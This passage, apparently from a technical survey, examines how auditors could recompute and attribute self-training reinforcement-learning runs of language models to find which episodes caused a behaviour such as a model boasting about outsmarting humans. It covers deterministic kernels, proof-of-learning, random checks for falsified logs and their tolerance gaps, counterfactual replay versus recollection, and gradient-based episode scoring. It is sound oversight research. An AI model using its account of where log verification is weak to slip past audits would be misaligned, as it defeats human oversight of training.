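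The hardware can also affect the result. Developers often split a model across several GPUs, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang et al., 2025) addresses this with kernels that use the same order however many GPUs share the work. Different types of GPU and different software versions can also change the rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) mentions an earlier system, RepDL, that aims for identical results across machines by fixing both rounding and order. An outside auditor without access to the developer's cluster would need a system like RepDL to get an exact match.

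Generation and training usually run on different software. Yao and colleagues showed in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* that the two can give the same token quite different probabilities under identical weights. Zhong and colleagues found that the average gap was small, but for a few tokens one probability was about 2.7 times the other (a difference of nearly 1 in log probability). Suppose one of these tokens has a positive advantage and the training software gives it the higher probability. If the original run used the generation software's value as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio $\rho$ was about 2.7 and clipping removed the token's effect on the update. An auditor who recalculates $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the training software gets a ratio of 1 and counts the token in full, so the recomputed update differs from the original even with the right text and weights.

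Many systems also generate new rollouts while the previous update is still running. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the rollouts then come from slightly older weights. In OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, even the lowest setting for this overlap gives a lag of about one step, according to its guide *Async Training & Partial Rollout*. An auditor can still recompute the update if the log records which version of the weights generated each stretch of tokens and the order in which the software used the batches. Rerunning the whole system is less reliable, because small differences in timing can put rollouts into different batches.

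### What exact repetition costs

The developer has to use repeatable kernels from the start, which slows down the original training run. Several teams have measured this slowdown. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from developers of the widely used generation program vLLM, describes a small training run in which the generation and training software gave identical probabilities. The table compares its slowdown with those of four other systems.

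| Source | What matched or improved | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Repeated answers to the same prompt | Generation took 42 seconds instead of 26 (62% longer) |
| LMSYS | Answers in different batches, and the training curves of two runs | Generation took 34% longer on average |
| vLLM | Token probabilities in generation and training | The run took 2.4 times as long |
| Jiang | Token probabilities much closer, but not reported as identical throughout | Each full training step took 25% longer |
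| Xin and colleagues | Regenerated rollouts, and token probabilities in generation and training | Generation took 3% longer per token; in another run, training as a whole took 18% longer per token |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models and hardware and some timed only generation, but the slowdown has clearly shrunk. vLLM's figure is probably out of date, because PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports making generation 48 times faster and training 9 times faster in the training software that vLLM's team used. Large developers have begun to adopt such methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes repeatable kernels for pretraining, later training and generation, and calls the slowdown minimal.

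LMSYS comes closest to what an auditor needs. Two separate reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, using SGLang with a training program called slime, produced identical curves. To get this match, the developers chose an older attention kernel, switched on repeatable modes in the training software and made the GPUs combine their results the same way each time. Identical curves are slightly weaker evidence than identical weights. At the time, SGLang's repeatable mode also did not support mixture-of-experts models, and its support for models split across more than two GPUs was unreliable.

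Xin and colleagues later worked with much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They regenerated 512 rollouts for each model, and all of them matched the originals exactly, even when the software processed them alongside different requests. Their method requires the same kind of GPU, the same software and the same settings each time. It covers generation and token probabilities, so it doesn't prove that repeating a weight update would give identical weights.

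An auditor therefore needs to know every setting that affects rounding. Jiang's system already records these settings in a list of the kernels, their versions, the precision of each calculation and how the software splits its sums. The generation and training programs compare fingerprints of this list to detect when their settings disagree. The full record should include the list with each checkpoint so that an auditor can make the same comparison.

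Matching the generation and training software can also improve performance, which gives developers their own reason to do it. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with mismatched software, its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With matching software, the reward rose to 0.753. But both Zhong and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab found that correcting for the mismatch in the loss could also keep training stable, and Jiang saw no meaningful improvement in reward from matching software over 50 steps. A developer who cares only about performance might reasonably choose the correction, even though it doesn't make training repeatable.

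### From proof-of-learning to self-generated data

Researchers proposed recomputing training as a form of verification before these methods existed. Jia and colleagues introduced the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints, a list of the data used between them, signatures of that data and the training settings. Someone else can then repeat selected parts. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact definition, in which a log is valid if every step satisfies

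$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\ g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a checkpoint, $x_i$ is the data used next, $g$ is the training procedure, and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding differences, but critics soon pointed out that it also leaves room for a false record. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is a prominent critique of the approach.

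Tolerance also limits what an honestly run check can establish about a single episode. If all 384 responses in a batch pushed the weights equally hard in the same direction, leaving one out would change the gradient by about 0.3%. If they pushed equally hard in unrelated directions, it would change by about 5%. A check that allows a 10% error could therefore confirm that the batch as a whole is roughly right without confirming that a particular episode was in it.

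Later work tried to make false records harder to produce. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that developers commit to a random seed before training, which leaves them less freedom to choose the order of the data afterwards. Models are also temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on, so a verifier can test whether particular data was in a recent batch. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, addressed the rounding problem. The developer trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results at set points, and records which way to round when a value is close to the boundary. With this method, training could be repeated exactly across three types of GPU, on models of up to 117 million parameters.

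These methods assume a fixed dataset. In a self-training loop, the model generates the data $x_i$, so the auditor has to check both that the rollouts came from the recorded checkpoint and that training on them produced the next one.

The overfitting test also needs adjusting, because reinforcement learning makes some text less likely. An auditor could instead check whether tokens with positive advantages became more likely and tokens with negative advantages became less likely. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for a different purpose. In the first ten steps of a run with mismatched software, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, while none did when the software matched. The test could therefore be useful for a whole batch but is unreliable for a single token in an ordinary run.

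Xin and colleagues mention several newer tools that verify generation, including EigenAI, which checks a model's output by running it again, and TOPLOC and DiFR, which tolerate rounding differences. Such tools could help an auditor check the rollouts, and the work by SGLang and slime suggests that weight updates can be repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", and the evidence supports that for a developer repeating its own work. However, none of the studies discussed here reports an outside auditor recomputing a reinforcement learning run from its logs.

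### How many segments to check

An auditor may not have the resources to recompute a whole run and can instead check segments at random, where a segment is the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints. Suppose there are 1,000 segments, $k$ of them have false records, and the auditor checks $n$. The chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - \binom{1000-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{1000}{n}$$

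If 10 of the 1,000 segments are false, about 260 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1 is false, $n$ checks find it with probability $n/1000$, so the auditor needs 950 checks for the same chance. Random checking is therefore much better at catching widespread falsification than at catching a single altered segment.

If each segment contains one update and the timings match Jiang's ordinary run, 260 checks would take about 11% of the original training time, and 950 would take about 39%. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce the number of segments, but rounding differences would build up over more updates in each one.

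The calculation assumes that a check always detects a false record. If the tolerance is loose enough that a check catches only half of them, the auditor needs about 520 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 false segments. With only 1 false segment, checking every segment once would give a 50% chance of finding it. The auditor should also choose the segments after the developer commits to the full set of records, since a developer who knew the choice in advance could make sure those segments were accurate.

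Random checks are suited to testing whether a log has been falsified, but to explain one behavior, it makes more sense for an auditor to concentrate on the updates that came before it. The "uh-oh" passage appeared at step 132 of its run, so only 131 updates could have affected the weights that produced it. An auditor with suitable hardware could recompute all 131 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

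## What it means for an episode to cause a behavior when the model shapes its own later data

Recomputing all 131 updates would confirm what the model trained on, but it wouldn't show how the model would have turned out without a particular episode. With a fixed dataset, an auditor can leave out one example, keep the rest and train again. In a self-training loop, the model wrote much of the remaining data after training on that episode, so it is unclear which data the auditor should keep.

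*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) covers this problem with proofs and small worked cases but no experiments on language models. Rege compares fixed-log replay with recollection, which the paper calls "conditional intervention", and works out when an auditor can learn the effect of recollection from logs alone.

### Two ways to remove an episode

Suppose an auditor wants to know the effect of an episode from step 90. Fixed-log replay and re-collection both remove the episode's contribution to update 90. From step 91 onward, fixed-log replay trains the changed model on the logged data, while re-collection trains it on data it generates itself.

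Recollection has no single result, because the model samples its outputs at random. Rege therefore defines an episode's effect as the difference between the average over futures that might follow without the episode and the average over those that might have followed with it. If an auditor reruns training once without the episode and a behavior disappears, this does not show that the episode caused the behavior, because it might also have disappeared in a rerun that kept the episode.

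In Rege's definition, an episode whose update is cancelled remains part of the history, so in an Absolute Zero-style loop the puzzle would stay in the buffer and could still appear in later prompts. To measure the puzzle's influence through those prompts, the auditor would also have to delete it from the buffer.

The auditor also has to decide whether deleting an episode should change the advantages of the others in its group. In the earlier example of one right answer and three wrong ones, deleting a wrong answer and recalculating the average would lower the right answer's advantage from 1.73 to 1.41. Part of the measured effect would then come from changes to other episodes.

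### Splitting the effect in two

Let $h$ be the history of the run up to and including the episode, and let $c$ be one possible continuation, meaning all the tasks, rollouts and rewards that come later. $F$ measures the behavior of interest in the final model, such as the probability that it boasts about outsmarting humans when given a certain prompt. The number $\epsilon$ changes how much the episode counts in its update: at 0 it counts as usual, and at −1 it doesn't count at all. The final weights are $\theta_\epsilon(h,c)$, and $Q_\epsilon(c \mid h)$ is the probability that the model goes on to produce continuation $c$. For a very small change in $\epsilon$, Rege shows that

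$$I_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{replay}} \mid h\big] + \sum_c \dot Q(c \mid h)\, F\big(\theta_0(h,c)\big)$$

Each $I$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as the episode is given more weight. $I_{\text{replay}}$ is this rate with the continuation held fixed, and $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid h]$ averages $I_{\text{replay}}$ over the continuations that the original model might have produced. $\dot Q(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which the probability of each continuation changes. The final sum measures the effect of these changes in probability, which $I_{\text{replay}}$ leaves out.

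When later data do not depend on the model, $\dot Q$ is zero and recollection has the same effect as replay does on average. Research on fixed datasets could therefore ignore the difference.

If the auditor removes the episode completely, the effect splits in the same way:

$$\sum_c Q_0(c \mid h)\big[F(\theta_{-1}(h,c)) - F(\theta_0(h,c))\big] + \sum_c \big[Q_{-1}(c \mid h) - Q_0(c \mid h)\big]\,F(\theta_{-1}(h,c))$$

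The sum on the left is the average replay effect, and the sum on the right comes from the shift in later data.

### A two-round example

A two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, is small enough to calculate by hand. The update rule below is Rege's, but the numbers do not come from the paper. If $p_t$ is the probability that the learner pulls arm 1 in round $t$, then

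$$\text{logit}(p_{t+1}) - \text{logit}(p_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\eta\, w_t R_t}{p_t} & \text{after a pull of arm 1} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{\eta\, w_t R_t}{1 - p_t} & \text{after a pull of arm 0} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ means $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $R_t$ is the reward, 0 or 1. The weight $w_t$ is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the round. A pull without a reward changes nothing. A rewarded pull makes that arm more likely, and the update is larger if the learner was unlikely to choose it.

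The learner starts at $p_1 = 0.5$ with a step size of 1. Arm 1 gives a reward 60% of the time and arm 0 gives one 40% of the time. In round 1 the learner pulls arm 1 and gets a reward, which raises the logit from 0 to 2 and the probability of arm 1 to 0.881. Without round 1 the probability stays at 0.5. The table lists the possible outcomes of round 2 and the probability of arm 1 after each.

| Round 2 | Chance, with round 1 | Chance, without round 1 | Final probability, with round 1 | Final probability, without round 1 | Replay effect of removal |
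|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 0.528 | 0.300 | 0.958 | 0.881 | −0.08 |
| Arm 1, no reward | 0.352 | 0.200 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.38 |
| Arm 0, reward | 0.048 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.119 | +0.12 |
| Arm 0, no reward | 0.072 | 0.300 | 0.881 | 0.500 | −0.38 |

If the log contains a rewarded pull of arm 1 in round 2, replay gives an effect of about −0.08. The average of the four replay effects, each weighted by how likely it is with round 1 in place, is about −0.20.

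For recollection, the auditor also changes the chances of each later pull. Removing round 1 lowers the average final probability from 0.880 to 0.538, an effect of about −0.34. The shift in later data accounts for −0.145 of this. Without round 1, the learner pulls arm 0 half the time instead of 12% of the time, and a reward for that pull lowers the probability of arm 1. An auditor who replayed only the logged second round would find less than a quarter of the recollection effect.

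Comparing the re-collected average of 0.538 with the logged result of 0.958 would also be a mistake, because part of the −0.42 difference comes from the learner's luck in round 2 rather than from removing round 1.

### When replay is a good substitute

Replay takes much less work than recollection because it requires no new data. But Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs. The paper's informal explanation is that a zero reward from the worse arm drives the learner toward the better one, but under the update rule above, a zero reward changes nothing. The proof instead uses a rewarded pull, and the signs differ because of how strongly the learner reacts to the next reward.

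The following numbers satisfy the conditions of the proof. The learner starts with a 25% chance of pulling arm 1. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one 95% of the time. The step size is 0.275 in round 1 and 1.5 in round 2. Pulling arm 1 in round 1 raises the probability of pulling it again to 50%. Removing that round raises the final probability by 0.012 under average replay but lowers it by 0.223 under recollection.

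If round 2 is fixed as another rewarded pull of arm 1, the learner without round 1 gets a bigger push from it, because arm 1 was less likely, and ends at 0.993 instead of 0.953. Under recollection, that learner pulls arm 1 in only a quarter of second rounds, so it usually doesn't get that push. Similarly, the logged puzzles might push a language model trained without a certain episode harder toward a habit, even though that model would rarely have written those puzzles.

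Smaller steps bring the two effects together. If the step size in the two-round example is 0.1 instead of 1, average replay gives −0.047 and recollection gives −0.050. Rege proves an upper limit on the gap for the bandit when the step size is small and the probability of each arm never falls below some value $b$. With a constant step size and $n$ rounds left, the limit is

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{L\, n^2 \eta^2}{16\, b^3}$$

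where $L$ is the fastest rate at which $F$ can change with the probability of arm 1. Halving the step size divides the limit by four, but doubling the number of remaining rounds multiplies it by four. A developer who takes half-size steps for twice as long gains nothing from this guarantee. The tiny learning rates used for language models therefore do not settle the matter, because the runs contain many updates. The gap may still be small in practice, as Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found in two simulated robot tasks.

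An auditor can also choose something between replay and recollection. In Rege's version, the changed learner generates the data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, a learner that kept the episode generates the data, and the changed learner continues to train on them. This is average replay when $L = 0$ and full recollection when $L$ covers all the remaining rounds.

The error is the sum of what the later rounds would have added. A round adds a lot when the removal still affects the weights, the new data depend strongly on those weights, and the final behavior depends strongly on the data. A short window is therefore riskiest in a loop that amplifies an early bias, the failure Yu and colleagues described.

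Published attribution methods differ in these choices, and Rege argues that papers often use similar language for different questions. Rege classifies methods by what they remove, what happens to later data, and what they measure at the end. A method might remove one use of an episode, or a training example wherever it appears. It might keep the later data fixed, regenerate some of them, or regenerate all of them. It might measure the change in the final model, the next checkpoint, or the total training reward.

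Rege classifies an earlier workshop paper by several of the *RL-IF* researchers as replay because it kept later rollouts fixed. *RL-IF*, by Liu and colleagues, defines removal so that later rollouts can change. Scores under the two definitions measure different effects, even for the same episode.

To explain how a model came to pursue a goal, an auditor will usually want the recollection effect on the final model. If an episode mainly contributed by leading the model to write many more tasks of the same kind, replay would attribute the goal to those tasks and miss the episode that led to them. Replay is better when the auditor wants to know what would happen if a developer deleted the episode from the saved data and trained on the rest.

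### What an auditor can work out from logs

Rege proves that, in general, no number of replays will reveal the recollection effect, even if the auditor knows the original probability of every possible future and can replay each one with the episode given any weight.

The proof uses a two-round system in which the outcome of round 2 is either 0 or 1 and alone determines the final model. With round 1 in place, each outcome has a 50% chance. Replay shows no effect from removing round 1, because it keeps the recorded outcome of round 2. In one version of the system, however, removing round 1 lowers the chance of outcome 1 to 12%, and in another it raises the chance to 88%. Both versions produce the same logs and replay results, so an auditor can't distinguish them without knowing how the source of later data responds to a change in the model.

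Rege also proves that logs are enough when the model affects later data only through actions whose probabilities the auditor can calculate. In this "action-only" case, the probability of each round splits into three parts:

$$K_\theta(x,a,r) = D(x)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\;P(r \mid x,a)$$

The environment supplies a situation $x$ with probability $D$, the model with weights $\theta$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta$, and the environment returns reward $r$ with probability $P$. $D$ and $P$ may depend on what has already happened but not directly on the weights. Removing an episode then changes the probability of a continuation by a factor of

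$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_s \frac{\pi_{\text{without}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{with}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

with one ratio for each later action. $D$ and $P$ cancel, so the auditor doesn't need to know how the environment works. In the two-round example, futures in which the learner pulls arm 1 get a factor of 0.5/0.881, or 0.57, and futures in which it pulls arm 0 get 0.5/0.119, or 4.19. Taking the original learner's possible futures, replaying each without round 1, and averaging the results with these factors gives 0.538, the same as recollection.

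Logged probabilities provide only the denominators of these ratios. To get the numerators, the auditor has to replay training without the episode and rescore the logged actions with the changed checkpoints. For an episode at step 90 and a behavior at step 132, this means repeating 42 updates and rescoring 41 steps of rollouts. The auditor therefore needs the full record and a way to repeat updates accurately.

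This result also concerns the whole range of possible futures, but a training log contains only one. In the two-round example, an estimate from a single second round would be 0.50 after a rewarded pull of either arm, 0.28 after an unrewarded pull of arm 1, or 2.10 after an unrewarded pull of arm 0. These average to the right answer, but 2.10 is too large to be a probability. A single log may therefore provide very little information about a question that an unlimited supply of logs would settle.

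### Self-set tasks and self-assigned rewards

A self-training loop doesn't fit the action-only case as it stands, because the situation $x$ depends on the model's weights when the model sets its own tasks, and the reward $r$ depends on them when it judges its own attempts. Rege shows that either dependence can make the recollection effect impossible to recover from logs if the auditor doesn't know the form of that dependence.

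But the auditor may well know. A proposer writes a task by sampling tokens, just as a solver writes an answer, and the software can log the probability of each token. The task can then count as an action, and so can the judge's verdict if the judge samples it. Each round's probability splits again:

$$K_\theta = E \cdot \pi_\theta(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot \pi_\theta(\text{attempts} \mid \text{task}) \cdot \pi_\theta(\text{verdict} \mid \text{task, attempts})$$

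$E$ covers everything that doesn't depend on the weights once the outputs are fixed, such as drawing examples from the buffer, running code and counting votes. It cancels as before. Rege does not make this argument, but it follows from the paper's definitions, and it seems right for many loops.

In *Absolute Zero*, for instance, the executor's result depends only on the program and the answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the model's own answers determine the reward by majority vote, but computing the vote only requires counting once the log contains every answer with its probability. A frozen judge, as in *Language Self-Play*, causes no difficulty either, because its weights don't change when an episode is removed.

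A judge that changes during training and scores answers deterministically is harder to handle. Suppose it gave an answer 0.70 in the original run and would give it 0.71 without the episode. That answer never earned 0.71 in the log, so reweighting the logged rewards can't account for the change. The auditor can treat scoring as part of the update rule and rescore each answer with the changed judge during the replay. This requires the judge's weights and training records.

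The argument also requires a complete log. Rejected proposals and discarded groups were outputs too, and they may have affected which tasks came next, so the product is missing factors if the software didn't record their probabilities. A less obvious gap appears when engineers change a setting after seeing a checkpoint's score on an unlogged test, because the weights then affect later training through a route the formula leaves out. Engineers can close this gap by logging the outputs of any evaluation that influenced the run. Changes they make after reading logged rollouts are already part of $E$, since those decisions depend only on recorded outputs.

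The probabilities must match how the software sampled. Small differences between generation and training software enter the ratios directly, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Sampling settings can cause larger errors. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys training software, reports and recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampling settings, 7 trained without correcting for a mismatch between those settings and the probabilities used in training. An auditor who used the training probabilities from such a run would get the wrong weights even with a perfect log.

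### Why overlap fails in long runs

Reweighting can only use futures that the original model might have produced, so anything that could happen without the episode must also have had some chance of happening with it. This requirement is called the overlap condition. It holds in the two-round example because the learner could pull either arm with or without the episode.

Under some sampling settings, overlap fails because the changed model can choose tokens that the original model never could. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and never selects the others. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to handle the resulting mismatch in training. Developers can apply the same cutoff when they calculate the update, or they can turn the cutoff off during generation. For attribution, only turning it off restores overlap. Saving the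 list of allowed tokens helps an auditor repeat the original update, but it doesn't provide examples of the tokens that only the changed model could choose.

The reverse case is just as damaging. If a logged token falls outside the changed model's cutoff, its ratio is zero, so the product that gives the whole continuation its weight is also zero. An auditor with only one continuation then has no usable data.

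Without a cutoff, a language model gives every token some probability, so the condition holds formally. In practice the condition becomes less useful as a run goes on, because $\Lambda$ multiplies one ratio for every later token. The variance of such products can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains for reinforcement learning in general.

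Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples this kind of reweighting needs. Under fairly general conditions the number is roughly

$$n \approx e^{D}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of interest is from the one that produced the samples. If the original learner pulls arm 1 half the time and the changed learner pulls it 60% of the time, $D$ is about 0.02 per round. After 100 rounds the auditor needs about 7 samples, and after 1,000 rounds about 560 million. Each sample is a whole sequence of rounds.

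A self-training run has many more steps than that. At 384 responses per step and about 200 tokens per response, the 41 steps between step 90 and step 132 contain over 3 million tokens. If removing one episode changes the later token probabilities so slightly that $D$ averages 0.00001 per token, the total is about 31.5, and the auditor would need roughly 50 trillion complete continuations of the run. With a tenth of that divergence per token, the auditor would need about 23, but the developer's log contains only one.

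*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that neither of two common ways to reduce the variance is guaranteed to help over a fixed number of steps. One of them weights how often each situation occurs instead of weighting whole sequences. It is a poor fit for a training run, because the situation includes the model's current parameters and so hardly ever repeats.

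Logged probabilities are therefore most useful over a short window, such as the few steps after an episode, where they can show whether removing the episode would have made the next puzzles much less likely. For a longer period, the auditor has to rerun training from a saved checkpoint, with and without the episode, and the compute required quickly becomes large. Even on FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, Liu, Tang and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing single records over two rounds.

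The number of reruns needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. If a behavior appears in 10% of reruns with an episode and 8% without it, the auditor needs about 3,200 reruns of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If removing every episode of the same type lowers the rate to 2%, about 135 of each are enough. Testing whether a type of experience caused a behavior may therefore be more practical than testing a single episode. The auditor would use replay, or another score that takes little compute, to decide which episodes to group.

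## How attribution methods score individual episodes

Rerunning training thousands of times to test one episode takes too much compute for a large model, so most attribution methods estimate the episode's effect from gradients. They compare the direction the episode pushed the weights with the direction that would strengthen the behavior. An episode gets a positive score if the two directions broadly agree and a negative score if they conflict.

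### Comparing two directions

The auditor first has to express the behavior as a number, $f(\theta)$, that changes smoothly with the weights $\theta$. For the "uh-oh" passage, $f$ could be the log probability of the passage given the prompt that preceded it. The gradient $\nabla f$ is then the direction in which small changes to the weights raise that probability fastest. An episode $z$ has a direction of its own, $u(z)$, which is the way the weights move when the software trains on that episode alone (the negative gradient of its loss). With a small learning rate $\eta$, training on the episode once changes the behavior by about

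$$\eta\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot u(z)$$

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. For example, suppose a model has two weights, with $\nabla f = (2, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$.

| Episode | Push on the two weights | Inner product | Estimated change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4) | 6 − 4 = 2 | +0.02 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |
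| C | (−2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | −0.03 |

Episode B moves both weights but has no immediate effect on the behavior. An episode's push is also proportional to its advantage. If episode A had received a negative advantage of half the size, its push would have been (−1.5, 2) and it would have weakened the behavior by 0.01. Searching the logs for a suspicious phrase can therefore mislead an auditor, because an episode that contains the phrase made the phrase less likely if its advantage was negative.

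The formula assumes that the weights move exactly along the gradient, but AdamW also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If those gradients were ten times larger for the first weight than for the second, episode A's push would be closer to (0.3, −4), and its inner product would be −3.4 instead of +2. The reinforcement learning methods below leave this scaling out of their scores, even in experiments that trained with Adam or AdamW. An auditor who has the optimizer's state could add the scaling.

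### Methods for fixed datasets

Three older methods use this comparison on datasets that exist before training. TracIn (2020) applies it at every update $j$ that used the example and adds up the results:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_j \eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot u_j(z)$$

TracIn accounts for the order of training but treats each update separately, so it does not capture how later updates may undo or magnify an earlier one.

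Influence functions, which researchers adapted to machine learning in 2017, add a correction for the shape of the loss:

$$\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} u(z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the rest of the data pulls the weights back strongly, so the correction reduces the example's effect there. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. TRAK (2023) saves computation by compressing each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers before comparing it with others.

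The larger obstacle for self-training is that influence functions assume the finished model is the best fit to one fixed dataset, and a model that keeps writing new tasks never has a fixed dataset. TracIn doesn't need that assumption, so researchers have built on it for reinforcement learning.

### Scoring the latest buffer

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of changing data by looking at one round of training at a time. It uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with the clipped loss described earlier. In each round, the agent collects a buffer of records, then trains on it several times before collecting more. The data are fixed during that training, so TracIn applies.

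Each record holds a situation, the action the agent took, the reward, the action's log probability, an estimate of the situation's value, and the advantage. The method scores every record in the buffer against one of two targets. The first is the log probability of a particular action $a$ in a particular situation $s$:

$$f_{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The second is a stand-in for how well the agent performs overall. It averages over actions from a reference version of the agent, weighting each by its advantage:

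$$f_{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

The reference is the agent at the start of the round, so the evaluation data also comes from the buffer. Each record gets one score, the sum of the inner products over the updates that used it. A faster version uses only the weights at the start of the round. It took 0.11 to 0.25 seconds per round on the control tasks, where training took 1.4 to 5 seconds.

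The action target is the closest match to what an auditor would ask. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues tracked which records contributed most to an agent learning to slow down behind another car. Early in training, these were records in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came mostly from similar traffic situations. Once learning had nearly finished, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise. The same three phases appeared in a task where an agent swings up a jointed arm.

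Hu and colleagues used the return target to look for harmful records. In FrozenLake, the grid game, the lowest-scoring records often had advantages with the wrong sign, such as a positive advantage for moving away from the goal. When they removed the negatively scored records from a single round and repeated it, the agent usually improved, while removing a similar number at random usually made it worse. In one round of the driving task, however, ordinary training was making the agent worse, and the scores became unreliable.

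Filtering in every round let agents match the best performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues then applied the method to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learning to produce less toxic text, this time scoring whole responses. With filtering, the model matched standard training in about a third of the rounds and a sixth of the running time. These gains came from a target that used the advantage at the end of each response. The original return target gave a faster start but ended no better than standard training.

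The return target has another problem when the model assigns its own rewards, because the advantages come from the same judge as the training signal. If the judge rewards confident nonsense, episodes that taught the model to produce it will score as helpful. An auditor investigating a suspected goal should therefore use the action target or another target that does not depend on the judge.

The method also covers only recent responses. For the passage at step 132, it would score the 384 responses in update 131 and none of the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a high score does not establish what removing the record would do.

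### Scoring episodes against preferred answers

Whole episodes from language models are also the unit in the method that Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, developed for training models to reason. People supplied the questions, and the models generated eight answers to each, for a buffer of 512 episodes. The target is a set of worked solutions that people prefer. Before each round of training, the software calculates the gradient that would make those solutions more likely, then compares each episode's gradient with it:

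$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(z)\cdot\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{preferred}}$$

Both terms are gradients of losses, so a positive score again means the episode pushes toward the target. The software discards every episode with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores. If three episodes remain with scores of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

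Shu and colleagues tested the method on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. They report a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings. In one of the larger gains, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 68.3% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 55.7% after ordinary PPO. Random filtering did consistently worse, so the gains did not come simply from training on less data.

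They also tested whether the scores carry information that the reward does not. They used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning in episodes with correct answers, and checked 100 of its labels by hand (93 agreed). For the Llama model on mathematics, 27.3% of the negatively scored episodes skipped essential steps, compared with 11.4% of the positively scored ones. The difference is large enough to help with filtering, but a negative score is weak evidence about any one episode, because the grader considered the reasoning sound in about 70% of the negatively scored correct answers.

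Scoring took an average of 0.12 seconds per episode, or about a minute for the full buffer. At that speed, an auditor could score the roughly 50,000 responses that preceded the "uh-oh" passage in under two hours, but Shu and colleagues timed a 1-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter one would take longer. The auditor would also have to replace the good solutions in the reference set with passages that show the behavior, and the results would depend heavily on which passages the auditor wrote or collected. Shu and colleagues warn that flaws in the reference set make their scores less accurate.

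PPO was chosen partly because it estimates advantages with a separate model, so each episode's gradient is fairly independent of the others. In a training loop that computes advantages from group averages, such as *Absolute Zero*, an auditor can still use the score by holding the logged advantages fixed, but the score then leaves out the episode's effect on its group.

### Carrying the effect through later updates

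A score from one round can even have the wrong sign. *RL-IF*, by Liu and colleagues, describes two records from LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. Both looked harmful when judged only by the immediate update but turned out to be helpful over a longer period. Records of an agent steadying the craft, for example, can mislead in this way. Judging by the immediate update also overestimated the long-term value of records from late in an attempt.

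RL-IF estimates the recollection effect of removing one use of a record. It follows $\delta$, the difference that the record has made to the weights. At the update that used the record, the difference is

$$\delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\,u(z)$$

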